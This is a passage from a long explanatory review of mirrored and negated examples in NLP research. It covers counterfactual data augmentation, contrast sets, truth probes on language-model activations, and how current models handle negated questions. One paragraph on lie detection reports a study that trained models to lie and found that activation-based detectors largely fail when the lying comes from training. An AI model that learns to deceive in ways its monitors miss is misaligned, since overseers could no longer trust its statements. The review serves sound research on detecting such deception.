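|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
| Words replaced | 79.7% | 68.6% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
| Words inserted | 67.8% | 79.3% | 66.3% | 55.0% |

Training on each type of edit helped by more than four points on that type and hurt on the other three, as the argument predicts. Training on a broader type, replacing whole phrases, transferred better to other types, but it also did worse than training on ordinary pairs when tested on quantifiers and negation. When Joshi and He mixed more types of edit while keeping the total at 1,400 examples, accuracy on MultiNLI rose.

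They also found that edited pairs beat ordinary ones on MultiNLI only when there were fewer than about 2,000 training examples. As the data grow, ordinary pairs keep adding new kinds of evidence, while the edits apparently repeat the same few types. The effect also depended on the model. Edited pairs lowered RoBERTa from 73.8% to 70.0%, while BERT's change from 59.7% to 60.2% was within the noise. Huang and colleagues had used RoBERTa and 8,300 pairs, so their result is consistent with both findings.

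The trouble with negation came more directly from the edits. They strengthened the link between negation and contradiction, the best-known cue in SNLI, which they were meant to remove. "No" was one of the ten words that Kaushik's workers most often inserted when they turned a hypothesis into a contradiction. Joshi and He found that contradictions made up a larger share of the hypotheses with a negation in the edited data than in the original data. On MultiNLI examples where the hypothesis has a negation but is not a contradiction, accuracy fell from 63.3% with ordinary training to 55.7% with edited pairs.

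### Better results for reviews

The evidence for film reviews is more favorable. The 2019 study found gains on reviews from other websites, and Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, repeated the comparison on test sets with equal numbers of positive and negative texts. Their paper makes the same kind of comparison as Huang and colleagues' paper, which came out the same month, but is not a direct reply to it. Each training set had about 3,400 reviews, either all original or half edited.

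| Test set | SVM, original | SVM, half edited | BERT, original | BERT, half edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon product reviews | 74.5% | 79.3% | 80.0% | 83.3% |
| Twitter posts | 63.1% | 66.8% | 72.6% | 82.8% |
| Yelp business reviews | 81.9% | 85.6% | 84.3% | 86.6% |

Two other kinds of model also improved on all three test sets. These gains can't come from more data, and the crowdworkers who edited film reviews did not influence what people wrote about household appliances.

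The paper's explanation is that the edited words cause the label or are caused by it, and that their meaning is more stable across subjects than, say, the link between horror films and bad reviews. To test this, Kaushik's team replaced words in the original training reviews with random ones. BERT's accuracy on Yelp fell by 31.4 points when they replaced the words that editors had changed, and by 13.6 points when they replaced all the other words, which were far more numerous. The editors had evidently found the words that matter most for reviews of other subjects. But the 13.6-point loss is substantial, which suggests that the words they left alone also contained useful evidence, as Joshi and He would expect.

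The two sets of results concern different tasks, so they don't contradict each other. Reviewers often state their verdict several times, and an editor has to change each statement for the new label to fit, so the edits cover many ways of expressing an opinion. In a short sentence pair, changing one word is enough to change the label. Reviews of films and restaurants also use much the same words for praise and blame. Katakkar, Yoo and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Benefits of Feature Feedback Under Distribution Shift*, studied a related method, in which people highlight the relevant words instead of editing them. It also helped with sentiment in new domains, but not with every task they tried.

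### Contrast sets

Gardner and colleagues proposed using edited examples only for testing. Their "contrast set" is a small group of edited versions of one test example, usually with different correct answers. They recommend that the people who built a dataset write the edits, because they know which abilities it is meant to test. The editors should also work without looking at a model's answers, or the set will reflect that model's weaknesses.

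They made such sets for ten existing datasets, with up to about 1,000 edited examples each. Most edits took one to three minutes. A model gets credit for "consistency" only if it answers the original and all its edited versions correctly. With only one edited version, this is the same as pair accuracy.

| Dataset and task | Original examples | Edited examples | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, film reviews | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
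| PERSPECTRUM, for or against a claim | 90.3% | 85.7% | 78.8% |
| BoolQ, yes-or-no questions about a text | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |
| NLVR2, sentences about two photos | 76.4% | 61.1% | 30.1% |
| UD English, grammatical structure | 64.7% | 46.0% | 17.3% |

The grammar examples show what the last column adds. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase that starts with "with" belongs to "talks". In "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". A program that always picks the same one of these two words gets one sentence right and the other wrong. The program tested got both sentences right in only 17.3% of pairs.

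The edited examples are not much harder for people, at least in the four datasets where the researchers tested one another. On IMDb they scored 94.3% on original reviews and 93.9% on edited ones. The largest drop in human scores, from 95.2% to 88.4%, was on the reading test Quoref, where a model's score fell from 70.5 to 55.4 on a comparable measure. Gardner and colleagues warn that a contrast set can reveal a model's errors near an example but can't show that the model is right everywhere near it, because nobody can write every possible edit.

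They deliberately supplied no contrast sets for training, because a model trained on edits by the same people can learn their editing habits instead of the task. Joshi and He's results suggest how misleading this could be. A model trained on insertions scored four points higher than one with ordinary training when tested on insertions, but 14 points lower when tested on changed negations, so a test with only insertions would have shown an improvement.

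Gardner and colleagues edited the same IMDb test reviews as Kaushik's crowdworkers, so the two groups' edits can be roughly compared. BERT got 84.2% of the experts' versions right. In the 2019 study, a BERT model with nearly the same score on the originals (93.2%) got 88.3% of the crowdworkers' versions right. The experts' edits were apparently harder, and testing only on the crowdworkers' edits would have made the model look better.

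### Flipped examples written by language models

By 2020, programs could rewrite a text with the opposite sentiment, but they were poor substitutes for people. Kaushik and colleagues tried four. When half of BERT's training reviews came from these programs, it scored between 61.8% and 78.4% on Amazon reviews, below the 80.0% it scored when trained only on ordinary reviews.

Later generators did better. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) allowed larger changes than a minimal edit to get more varied text, and in some settings its reviews were better training data than human edits. The amount of generated data also matters. *CREST* (2023) presents a method for generating edited reviews and reports that adding validated machine-written versions equal to 4% of the IMDb training data improved accuracy on other review sites more than human edits did. Accuracy on those sites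 began to fall when the share reached 85%.

Language models can now write such examples in any quantity, so the main difficulty is making sure that the new label is correct. One approach is to check the label with a classifier. In *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026), a language model rewrites a text, and BERT is then used to test whether the new version gets the intended label. If it doesn't, the language model receives feedback, such as its own written criticism of the attempt, and tries again for a limited number of rounds. When Qwen3-32B was used for the rewriting, a simple one-shot prompt changed BERT's label for 68% of film reviews and 52% of SNLI pairs with a rewritten hypothesis. Repeated attempts with written criticism raised these rates to 98% and 75%.

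Checking whether BERT's answer changes is a weak test of new training data, because its answer may change when the correct answer has not. If BERT associates "nobody" with contradiction, a new hypothesis containing "nobody" can pass the check whether or not it contradicts the premise. Training on it would then strengthen the cue. Still, Wang and colleagues report that training on their rewritten texts improved accuracy on both the original test sets and sets that people had edited. The gain on the edited sets is more convincing because those edits came from a different process. *Truth or Twist?* (2025) is devoted to the question of which model to use for the check.

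A stricter approach uses several judges. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, looked for the word pairs in SNLI hypotheses that best predict a label, such as "nobody is". GPT-5-mini then rewrote the premise but not the hypothesis. In one example, it moved two boys on a trampoline "inside", which changed the label of "The boys are outside" from entailment to contradiction. GPT-5-mini judged its own rewrites alongside Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Román Jaimes kept only those approved unanimously. The test examples were also checked by hand.

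The training set for ELECTRA-Small, a small relative of BERT, had 14,631 original pairs with these cues, a rewritten partner for each, and 29,262 ordinary SNLI pairs. Each round of training used a new random sample of ordinary pairs to keep the model from forgetting what it had learned. The model's pair accuracy on 468 test pairs rose from 63.5% to 81.0%, while its accuracy on ordinary SNLI examples fell from 89.4% to 88.4%.

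The gain is large for a loss of one point, but the training and test examples came from the same pipeline and share more than GPT-5-mini's style. No rewritten pair has the label "neutral", because entailments became contradictions and vice versa, while neutral pairs became one or the other. A model that learned to recognize GPT-5-mini's premises could therefore rule out one of the three answers in the test without reading the hypothesis. Testing the model on pairs that people had edited would show how much of the gain remains.

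Language models also make it easier to choose the kinds of edits, which is where Joshi and He saw the main weakness. *SALAD* (2025) finds the types of words, such as adjectives, that most affect a classifier's accuracy, then has a language model change words of those types to flip the label. This concentrates the edits on evidence the classifier already uses, so it may do little to help it use evidence it has missed. *ScienceJudge* (2026) instead collects patterns of error from real mistakes in reporting scientific results and applies them to other claims to create training examples. The range of edits then depends on the mistakes people make, not on what first occurs to an editor told to change as little as possible.

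## Negated statements as a test of truth probes

Mirrored examples usually test a language model's answers, but they can also test truth probes. A truth probe is a simple classifier trained to tell true statements from false ones using the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing a text. Researchers proposed truth probes because a model may produce a false sentence even when its activations carry the information that the sentence is false. A reliable probe could flag such sentences before anyone relied on them.

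### Reading truth from activations

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers for every token. To build a probe, researchers run the model on statements they have labeled true or false. They record the list at one layer for a token at the end of each statement, where information from the whole sentence is available, and train the probe to predict the labels from these lists alone.

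Many probes are linear, which means that they multiply each number by a weight and add up the results. With h for the activation and w for the weights, the probe's estimate is

P(true) = σ(w · h),

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. One can picture w as an arrow in the space of possible activations, and researchers call this arrow a truth direction. The further an activation lies along it, the higher the estimate.

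Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, used a small neural network as their probe. They collected 6,084 statements on six topics, such as cities, companies and chemical elements. Most of the false statements use a value from another row of the same data table, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They trained the probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth. With activations from the best layer, its accuracy averaged 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLaMA 2 7b. Asking OPT-6.7b directly, with a few labeled examples in the prompt, gave only about 54%.

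Testing a probe on a new topic doesn't rule out the possibility that it detects some other feature accompanying truth in every topic, such as the probability the model assigns to the sentence. Azaria and Mitchell argued against probability as the explanation with a short list of extra statements, on which the probe did much better than the sentence probabilities. The list includes two negated statements, "Jennifer Aniston is not an actress" and "Humans don't need water", and the probe correctly gave both a low score. But both are false, so a probe that gave every negated sentence a low score would have passed too.

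### One city in four versions

A better check also includes negated statements that are true. Here is one city with two countries, with and without "not":

| Statement | Label | City and country go together |
|---|---|---|
| The city of Paris is in France. | True | Yes |
| The city of Paris is in Japan. | False | No |
| The city of Paris is not in France. | False | Yes |
| The city of Paris is not in Japan. | True | No |

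Adding "not" inverts the label but doesn't change the association between the city and the country. A probe that tracks this association gets the first two statements right and the last two wrong. The negated statements alone are therefore a reversed test, in which the cue predicts the wrong label, while all four together are a balanced test, in which it doesn't predict the label at all. The word "not" doesn't predict the label either, since one of the two statements containing it is true and the other is false.

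Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, measured the correlation between a statement's truth and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to it. The correlation was 0.85 for 1,496 statements about cities and −0.63 for the negated versions. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model still assigned "France" a higher probability than any other country.

### Probes that failed on negations

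Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes for a larger model, LLaMA 30b, and tested them on negated statements about scientific facts and companies, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of these statements were true. The table gives accuracy for three of the model's 60 layers. The columns marked "wider" are for probes also trained on the un-negated versions of the test statements and on the negated statements from the other topic.

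| Layer | Facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, wider | Companies | Negated companies | Negated companies, wider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% | 74.2% | 43.1% | 59.6% |
| 56 | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% | 76.6% | 46.0% | 62.9% |
| 60 | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% | 72.2% | 55.5% | 56.7% |

Without the wider training, five of the six scores on negations are below chance. But the probes scored higher on the negated facts than the 18% or so they would have got by ignoring negation, so they were partly sensitive to it. Like the SVM on edited film reviews, they seem to have used a mixture of features.

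The training data makes the probes' poor scores after wider training less surprising than Levinstein and Herrmann found them. The probes tested on negated facts had trained on 550 negated statements and more than 16,000 affirmative ones. They had also trained on "The earth orbits the sun" with the label "true", which would mislead any probe that hadn't learned what negation does.

Levinstein and Herrmann tested a second kind of probe too, which Collin Burns and colleagues had introduced in 2022. It trains on pairs of a statement and its negation, without any labels. If p⁺ is the probe's output for the statement and p⁻ its output for the negation, training minimizes

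(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term requires the two outputs to add up to one, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second keeps the probe from outputting 0.5 for every statement. But nothing in the formula refers to truth, so a probe that outputs 0.97 for "The earth is flat" and 0.03 for "The earth is not flat" has a penalty of only 0.0009.

The probes exploited this loophole by learning to detect negation. At the last layer, their average output was 0.968 for affirmative statements and 0.035 for negated ones, and their accuracy was 55%. Burns and colleagues had tried to prevent this by rescaling the activations of the two groups separately, but that did not help here. Mirrored pairs without labels thus gave the probes a new cue, because "not" appears in only one member of each pair.

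### Directions for truth and polarity

Marks and Tegmark responded by adding labeled negated statements to the training data. They argue that a model may represent several features that correlate with truth in affirmative statements, such as close association. Adding "not" reverses the correlation between close association and the label, but not the one between truth and the label. A probe trained on both affirmative and negated statements should therefore learn truth rather than association.

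Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal* (2024), turned a similar idea into a geometric model with two directions. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p, the polarity, be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The activation is then roughly

μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P,

where μ is the average for statements of that kind. The general truth direction t_G separates true from false in the same way for all statements. The polarity direction t_P also separates them, but the opposite way round for negated ones.

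Suppose t_G points east on a map and t_P points north, and truth shifts an activation one unit east and two units north. A probe trained only on affirmative statements will point in this same direction, from the average false statement to the average true one. The probe's score for a statement is the east coordinate plus twice the north coordinate.

| Statement | Label | East | North | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
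| Paris is in France | True | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Paris is in Japan | False | −1 | −2 | −5 |
| Paris is not in France | False | −1 | 2 | 3 |
| Paris is not in Japan | True | 1 | −2 | −3 |

The probe gets both negated statements wrong. The north coordinate is positive whenever the country is France, with or without "not", so for statements like these the polarity direction could simply be Marks and Tegmark's close association. If the probe trains on all four statements, the true ones average one unit east and the false ones one unit west, both with zero north. The difference between these averages points due east, so it no longer includes the cue.

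More generally, suppose the general shift has length g, the polarity shift has length d, and the two are perpendicular. A probe trained on affirmative statements gives them the score τ(g² + d²) and negated statements the score τ(g² − d²). It labels negated statements correctly if the general shift is larger, does no better than chance if the two are equal, and gets them backwards if the polarity shift is larger.

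Marks and Tegmark found all three cases in a single model, LLaMA-2-13B. In the early layers, the direction separating true from false city statements was opposite to the one for their negations. The two directions were at right angles around layer 12 and had aligned by layer 15.

Adding mirrored statements to the training data made Marks and Tegmark's probes more accurate on other datasets, but most of the gain from negated statements about cities was on another set of statements with "not", about the meanings of Spanish words. This recalls Joshi and He's finding that training on one type of edit mainly helps with that type. A more encouraging result came from mirroring statements like "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" by replacing "larger" with "smaller". Adding these mirrored statements also helped, although they contain no "not" and have nothing to do with Spanish. One reason may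 be that they offset a number cue. All the numbers lie between 51 and 99, so a statement that starts with "Ninety-eight is larger than" is almost always true, and its mirrored version is almost always false.

Marks and Tegmark also checked whether the model uses the directions that the probes find. They added the truth direction to the activations of false statements about Spanish words and measured how far the model's answer moved toward "true". On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model rated the false statements true as confidently as it rated true ones. For their simplest probe on LLaMA-2-13B, adding negated statements about cities to the training data raised the effect from 0.77 to 0.85, but adding "smaller than" statements lowered it from 0.71 to 0.26. A more accurate probe can therefore find a direction that affects the model's answers less, and Marks and Tegmark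 had no explanation for this.

Bürger and colleagues trained a probe that estimates both directions and uses the general one to classify statements as true or false. According to Bürger's summary of *Truth is Universal*, it labeled 94% of simple statements correctly. It also reached 95% on 52 scenarios in which LLaMA3-8B produced lies, compared with 79% for an ordinary linear probe. The conference abstract gives results from an earlier version, with 82% for the lies.

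### Newer models and other changes

Truth probes now handle negation much better, at least at a suitable layer. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) disputes that the probes caused the earlier failures. It trained probes for Llama models of different sizes on affirmative statements, tested them on the negations, and found more consistent truth directions in the more capable models. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted Bürger's general direction to Qwen3-32B, and the direction separated true from false perfectly among affirmative statements and among negated ones.

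Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, repeated the city test at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. They measured AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement higher than a random false one, which is 0.5 for guessing. From layer 4 on, probes trained on affirmative statements had an AUROC of nearly 1 on new affirmative statements, but in layers 4 to 10 their AUROC on negations was close to 0. In the middle layers, their AUROC was high on both.

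The strengths of the two directions fit this pattern. At layer 7, the polarity direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction for about 10%, so g² − d² is negative. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues studied, both accounted for about 33%. In later layers, the general direction accounted for more than the polarity direction. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction picture describes a stage in the model's processing rather than a universal property. But the choice of layer can't fully explain the earlier failures, because Levinstein and Herrmann used layers near the end of their model. An older model and more varied statements may have contributed.

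Other changes to the statements can still make probes perform worse. Poulis and colleagues used sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on these sentences scored 0.82, so the activations contained information about the answer, but a probe trained on the same kind of sentence with only two cities scored 0.57. Probes trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple city statement changed the truth direction almost completely, and probes trained without the question did much worse in some layers. Poulis and colleagues tested only models with up to nine billion parameters, so larger ones may do better.

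In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) found that probes transferred well between short conversations that ended on a lie but poorly to longer ones.

Varying the wording makes the negation test harder, because a probe can't succeed by learning how a single word affects the activations. For the statement that water consists of hydrogen and oxygen, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) includes "Water contains no hydrogen atoms" and "Water is composed of nitrogen and carbon" as well as the version with "not".

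Another safeguard is to measure how much the wording alone gives away, as a partial-input test does for a benchmark. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each probe's score with a floor, which is what simple features of the input already predict, and a ceiling, which is what the full input could predict:

(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

With a floor of 0.8 and a ceiling of 1, for instance, a probe that scores 0.9 has covered only half the distance between them. Garg applied such floors to four well-known probing studies, including one on truth, and found that the text itself largely explained some of their claims, while others held up.

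### Properties that reverse along with truth

Negation can separate truth from another property only if adding "not" affects the two differently. Common belief usually changes along with truth. Nearly everyone believes that Paris is in France and not in Japan, so a probe that tracks common belief gets all four city statements right. Levinstein and Herrmann list common belief among many properties that a probe could track instead of truth, along with being verifiable and being socially acceptable to say. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their simple, uncontroversial statements can't rule out such alternatives.

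Popular misconceptions would better test whether a probe tracks truth or common belief. Many people think bats are blind, so a probe that tracks common belief should get both "Bats are blind" and "Bats are not blind" wrong. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) shows in a very small model that a truth direction can form because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, which makes the distinction between true and false useful for predicting text. If popular misconceptions also tend to appear together, a model could learn a direction for common belief in the same way.

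A probe may also depend on a feature that all the test statements share. In the discussion below Bürger's summary, a reader asked whether the general direction might reverse for French text, just as the polarity direction reverses for negations. Bürger replied that the team could not rule out a reversal for every possible change, but pointed to the probe's good results on new topics, new types of statement and lies produced by a model.

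Even a probe that tracks truth may not show what the model uses when it answers. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested base models, which have learned only to continue text, on negated statements about geography. In two of them, probes separated true statements from false ones perfectly, but one model's answers were only weakly related to the truth, and the other model tended to rate false statements as truer than true ones. Further training of the kind that turns a base model into a chat assistant corrected this reversal.

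Detecting lies requires cases in which a model asserts the opposite of what it represents as true, which a list of true and false statements doesn't contain. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving trained 13 models to lie and used the models' written reasoning to verify that they believed the opposite of what they said. Detectors worked better on more capable models when a prompt told the models to lie, but every detector based on activations did much worse when the lying came from training. The team concluded that no existing detector can support high-confidence claims about whether a model is lying.

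## Negated questions put to current language models

A model can get a negated example wrong because it lacks the ability the benchmark is meant to test, or because it has that ability but misinterprets the negation. For example, a model might answer "Madrid" both when asked for the capital of Spain and when asked which city is *not* the capital. The first answer shows that the model can recall the capital, but its score on the negated question alone would suggest that it can't.

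The same doubt applies to BERT's score of 50% on the hand-negated claims in ARCT, although in that case partial-input tests gave separate evidence of cues. Without such evidence, a tester needs another way to distinguish the two explanations.

### NeQA and the two abilities it combines

NeQA is a set of multiple-choice questions negated so that a different answer becomes correct. It was one of 11 winners of the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) classes it as a "distractor task", one that contains an easier task that a model can do instead of the real one. Here the easier task is to answer the question as if the "not" were missing.

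The organizers had to make sure that the labels were right, because wrong labels also produce inverse scaling. They note that larger models would almost certainly do worse on a true-or-false quiz with a reversed answer key. The organizers had crowdworkers, who could use the internet, answer a sample of questions from every winning task. On NeQA, which then had 300 questions, the workers' answers matched the labels 98.0% of the time.

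In *Beyond Positive Scaling*, Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023) describe a larger version with 1,718 two-option questions. One question originally asked what pushing on a pedal is an example of, and the correct answer was "force". They changed "is" to "isn't" and made the wrong option "speed" the correct answer and "force" the wrong one. Some of the resulting questions are strange, such as "Child does not want?", for which the correct answer is "marriage" and the wrong one is "love". With only two options, a person can still work out the intended answer. The 98.0% agreement applies only to the earlier 300 questions.

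Zhang and colleagues explain the scaling by splitting the task into answering the original question and noticing the negation. A little algebra shows why this works. Let q be the share of original questions that a model gets right, and r the share of negated questions on which it reverses its answer. If it reverses, it is right whenever its original answer was right, and if it doesn't, it is right only when its original answer was wrong. Assuming that reversing is unrelated to being right, its score on the negated questions is

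rq + (1 − r)(1 − q).

| | q = 0.6 | q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| r = 0.1 | 42% | 18% |
| r = 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| r = 0.9 | 58% | 82% |

The more answers a model has learned, the lower its score if it rarely detects negation (top row) and the higher its score if it usually does (bottom row). The middle row is difficult to interpret on a mirrored test because a score of 50% is compatible with any amount of knowledge.

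The experiments fit this account. On 100 of the questions, larger models did worse in three of four model families when the prompt contained only the question. When the prompt also included worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, larger models did better in all four families. Zhang and colleagues also measured how well GPT-3 models could tell an original question from its negated version. Small models did this poorly, but performance rose sharply at a certain model size, and with better prompts the rise occurred in smaller models.

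### How often newer models repeat their answer

Models much newer than GPT-3 still have this problem. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) compared answers to plain and negated prompts from six benchmarks. Two test factual knowledge (PopQA and RippleEdits), two test reasoning about invented worlds or people (PhantomWiki and SynthWorlds), and two ask questions about images (GQA and PTR). They added "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" to each prompt and left everything else the same, which gave 105,048 pairs after filtering.

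A pair counts only if the model answered the plain prompt correctly, so a lack of knowledge can't explain a failure. Yoon and colleagues measured how often the answer changed under negation, and how often the new answer was of the right kind, such as a city for a question about a capital. The table gives averages across the benchmarks for six of the eight models.

| Model | Plain prompts correct | Answer changed under negation | New answer of the right kind |
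|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3% | 28.9% | 87.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.6% | 39.1% | 94.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3% | 48.0% | 95.5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.2% | 52.9% | 96.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3% | 60.3% | 95.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.8% | 62.6% | 97.8% |

Even the best of these models repeated its original answer in more than a third of cases. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 are recent commercial models, but neither is among the strongest now available, which may well do better. Within the Gemma 3 family, larger models did better, with the rate of changed answers rising from 39.1% to 47.4% and then 62.6%.

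GPT-5.6 Luna also judged whether two answers meant the same thing. Using a model to grade itself is not ideal, but on a sample of Gemma's answers, its verdicts on repetition matched those of the majority of three human judges 98% of the time.

The higher the probability a model assigned to its original answer, the more often it repeated that answer when the prompt was negated. Models also favored certain answers to negated prompts, such as "Paris" for capitals. "Paris" is correct when the prompt asks for a city that is not the capital of Spain, but wrong when it asks about France. In 42 of 44 combinations of model and benchmark, the answer changed less often when the original answer was also the favored one.

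Yoon and colleagues appear not to have had people answer the questions, so it is unclear whether people would do better than the models. The three human judges, all co-authors of the paper, only assessed the wording of 240 negated prompts and the quality of 240 sets of model answers. "What is not the capital of Spain?" is an odd question because nearly any answer is correct. Someone who heard it in conversation might assume the speaker had misspoken and say "Madrid".

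The oddness of such questions can't be the whole explanation. RippleEdits uses unfinished sentences, such as one that stops after saying that a footballer's occupation "is not", and these are easier to take literally. All eight models changed their answers less often on these than on PopQA's questions. But without human scores, we can't tell how far the models fall short of ordinary readers.

### A mechanism that weakens the original answer

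Yoon and colleagues also looked for the cause inside four of the open models, mainly Gemma 3 12B. They copied parts of a model's internal activity from a plain prompt into the negated version of that prompt, or the reverse, and measured how far the preferred answer shifted.

When a language model reads "What is not the capital of Spain?", the word "not" affects the last position in the prompt mostly indirectly. In the early layers, it changes the activations at "the capital of", the words that name the kind of answer. In the middle layers, the effect spreads from those words to the last position, where the model forms its answer. The change there points in much the same direction for very different questions, so it doesn't yet specify an alternative to Madrid.

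In the later layers, some attention heads (the components that carry information from earlier words) then draw less on "Spain", which weakens the retrieval of "Madrid". Other heads in these layers draw more on "the capital of", which keeps the answer a city. Some neurons in these layers also raise the probability of particular cities, and they tend to favor the same ones whichever city the model should avoid.

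The model makes the answer less likely and a stock alternative more likely, and the result is correct if this shift is large enough. It therefore doesn't seem to work out the answer and then exclude it. In one important attention head, attention to words like "Spain" fell from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model succeeded, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when it repeated its answer. Doubling the negation-related changes in 256 neurons changed 41% of the repeated answers.

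The evidence for a single direction is much stronger in some models than in others. Yoon and colleagues subtracted that direction from the activations when the model had handled negation correctly, and counted how often the original answer came back. The rate rose from 4.6% to 41.8% in Gemma 3 12B, but only from 1.1% to 11.6% in Qwen3.5 9B. They contrast the models with people, who are thought to use the original meaning to decide what to exclude, but the evidence about people comes from earlier psychology experiments with other materials.

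This mechanism counts against the simple formula above, which treats noticing negation as unrelated to knowing the answer. If confident answers are the hardest to suppress, a model can fail most often on the negated versions of the questions it otherwise answers best.

### Training a model to change its answer

The remedy that Yoon and colleagues propose is to make the push stronger where the original answer is more confident. Their method, Adaptive Logit Inversion Training, works on logits, the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before turning them into probabilities. If z is the list of logits for the plain prompt and z′ the list for the negated one, the training target is

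z + β(z′ − z).

With β = 1, this is the model's response to the negated prompt. A larger β exaggerates the change that the negation causes. The method uses the smallest β at which some alternative beats the original answer by a required margin, which grows with the original answer's lead.

Suppose the plain question gives "Madrid" a logit of 10 and "Paris" 7, and the negated question gives "Madrid" 8.5 and "Paris" 8. "Madrid" still has the higher logit. Its original lead was 3, so if the required margin is half of that, "Paris" has to end up ahead by 1.5. The negation lowered "Madrid" by 1.5 and raised "Paris" by 1. Multiplying these changes by β = 1.8 and adding them to the plain logits gives 7.3 for "Madrid" and 8.8 for "Paris". Training then moves the model toward these values on negated prompts while penalizing changes on plain ones.

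The team trained Gemma 3 12B on PopQA and compared the method with three standard methods. The table gives results on the other five benchmarks. Diversity is the share of answers that differ from the most common answer for each kind of question.

| Training | Answer changed | New answer of the right kind | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 96.6% | 80.1% |
| Adaptive Logit Inversion | 85.0% | 97.6% | 76.3% |
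| Fine-tuning on alternative answers | 86.5% | 99.1% | 39.1% |
| Unlikelihood training | 89.4% | 57.7% | 84.5% |
| Direct Preference Optimization | 99.2% | 52.6% | 83.7% |

Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of an unwanted answer, and Direct Preference Optimization trains a model to prefer one answer to another. Both made the model change its original answer, but almost half of the new answers were of the wrong kind. Ordinary fine-tuning trained it to give a few stock replies. When the stock reply was itself the answer to avoid, the rate of changed answers fell from 34.2% to 18.8%. The new method raised it to 40.2%, which is still poor.

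None of these measures is designed to test prompts in which a "not" should leave the answer unchanged. A model that had only learned to change its answer whenever a prompt contains a negation would score well on the second column.

### Yes-or-no questions and nested negation

Most mirrored tests offer a choice between two answers, so a model doesn't have to come up with an alternative, which seems to make negation much easier. In *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) call the requirement for yes-or-no questions negation consistency. Exactly one of a statement and its negation is true, so a model must not accept both or reject both. They cite the older model LLaMA-2 70B, which answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not an organism.

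In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) tested newer models on 350 families of five questions. Each family has a base question and four reworded versions, for example with a negation, a double negation or the passive voice. A model counts as consistent on a family only if it answers all five questions correctly.

GPT-5.4 answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly and was consistent on 86.6% of the families. Some gap is inevitable because each family gives the model five chances to make a mistake. If errors were independent and every version were as easy as the base question, consistency would be 0.989⁵, or 94.6%. The results by category show that the remaining eight percentage points come from a few kinds of question.

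| Category | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-step inference | 100% | 100% |
| Syllogisms | 94% | 94% |
| Propositional logic | 86% | 100% |
| Conditional fallacies | 84% | 98% |
| Nested negation | 50% | 94% |
| Quantifiers ("all", "some") | 92% | 20% |

GPT-5.4 answered both the base question and its singly negated version correctly in 98.6% of families. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 48.0% in the study by Yoon and colleagues. The models and questions differed, but the gap is so wide that the type of question is probably a large part of the reason, since changing "yes" to "no" is much easier than finding a different answer, such as another city.

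The families with nested negation wrap a plain fact, such as cats being mammals, in two or three layers of "it is not the case that". GPT-5.4 was consistent on half of them. People find such sentences hard too, but Gu and Chen did not test any people. High reasoning effort, a setting that has the model work through a problem before it answers, raised the result to 94%, so the failures on nested negation came largely from answering without working through the layers. A prompt that asked for step-by-step thinking left overall consistency unchanged.

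The sharp drop in accuracy on quantifiers is unrelated to reading "not". With high effort, GPT-5.4 answered "cannot be determined" to 119 of 250 questions, and all 119 answers are wrong according to the labels. Gu and Chen call this overcautious, but some of the answers may have been defensible. In modern logic, "all unicorns have horns" does not imply that some unicorns have horns, because there may be no unicorns. Gu and Chen checked the labels by hand but did not measure agreement between independent annotators.

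### Questions that invite agreement

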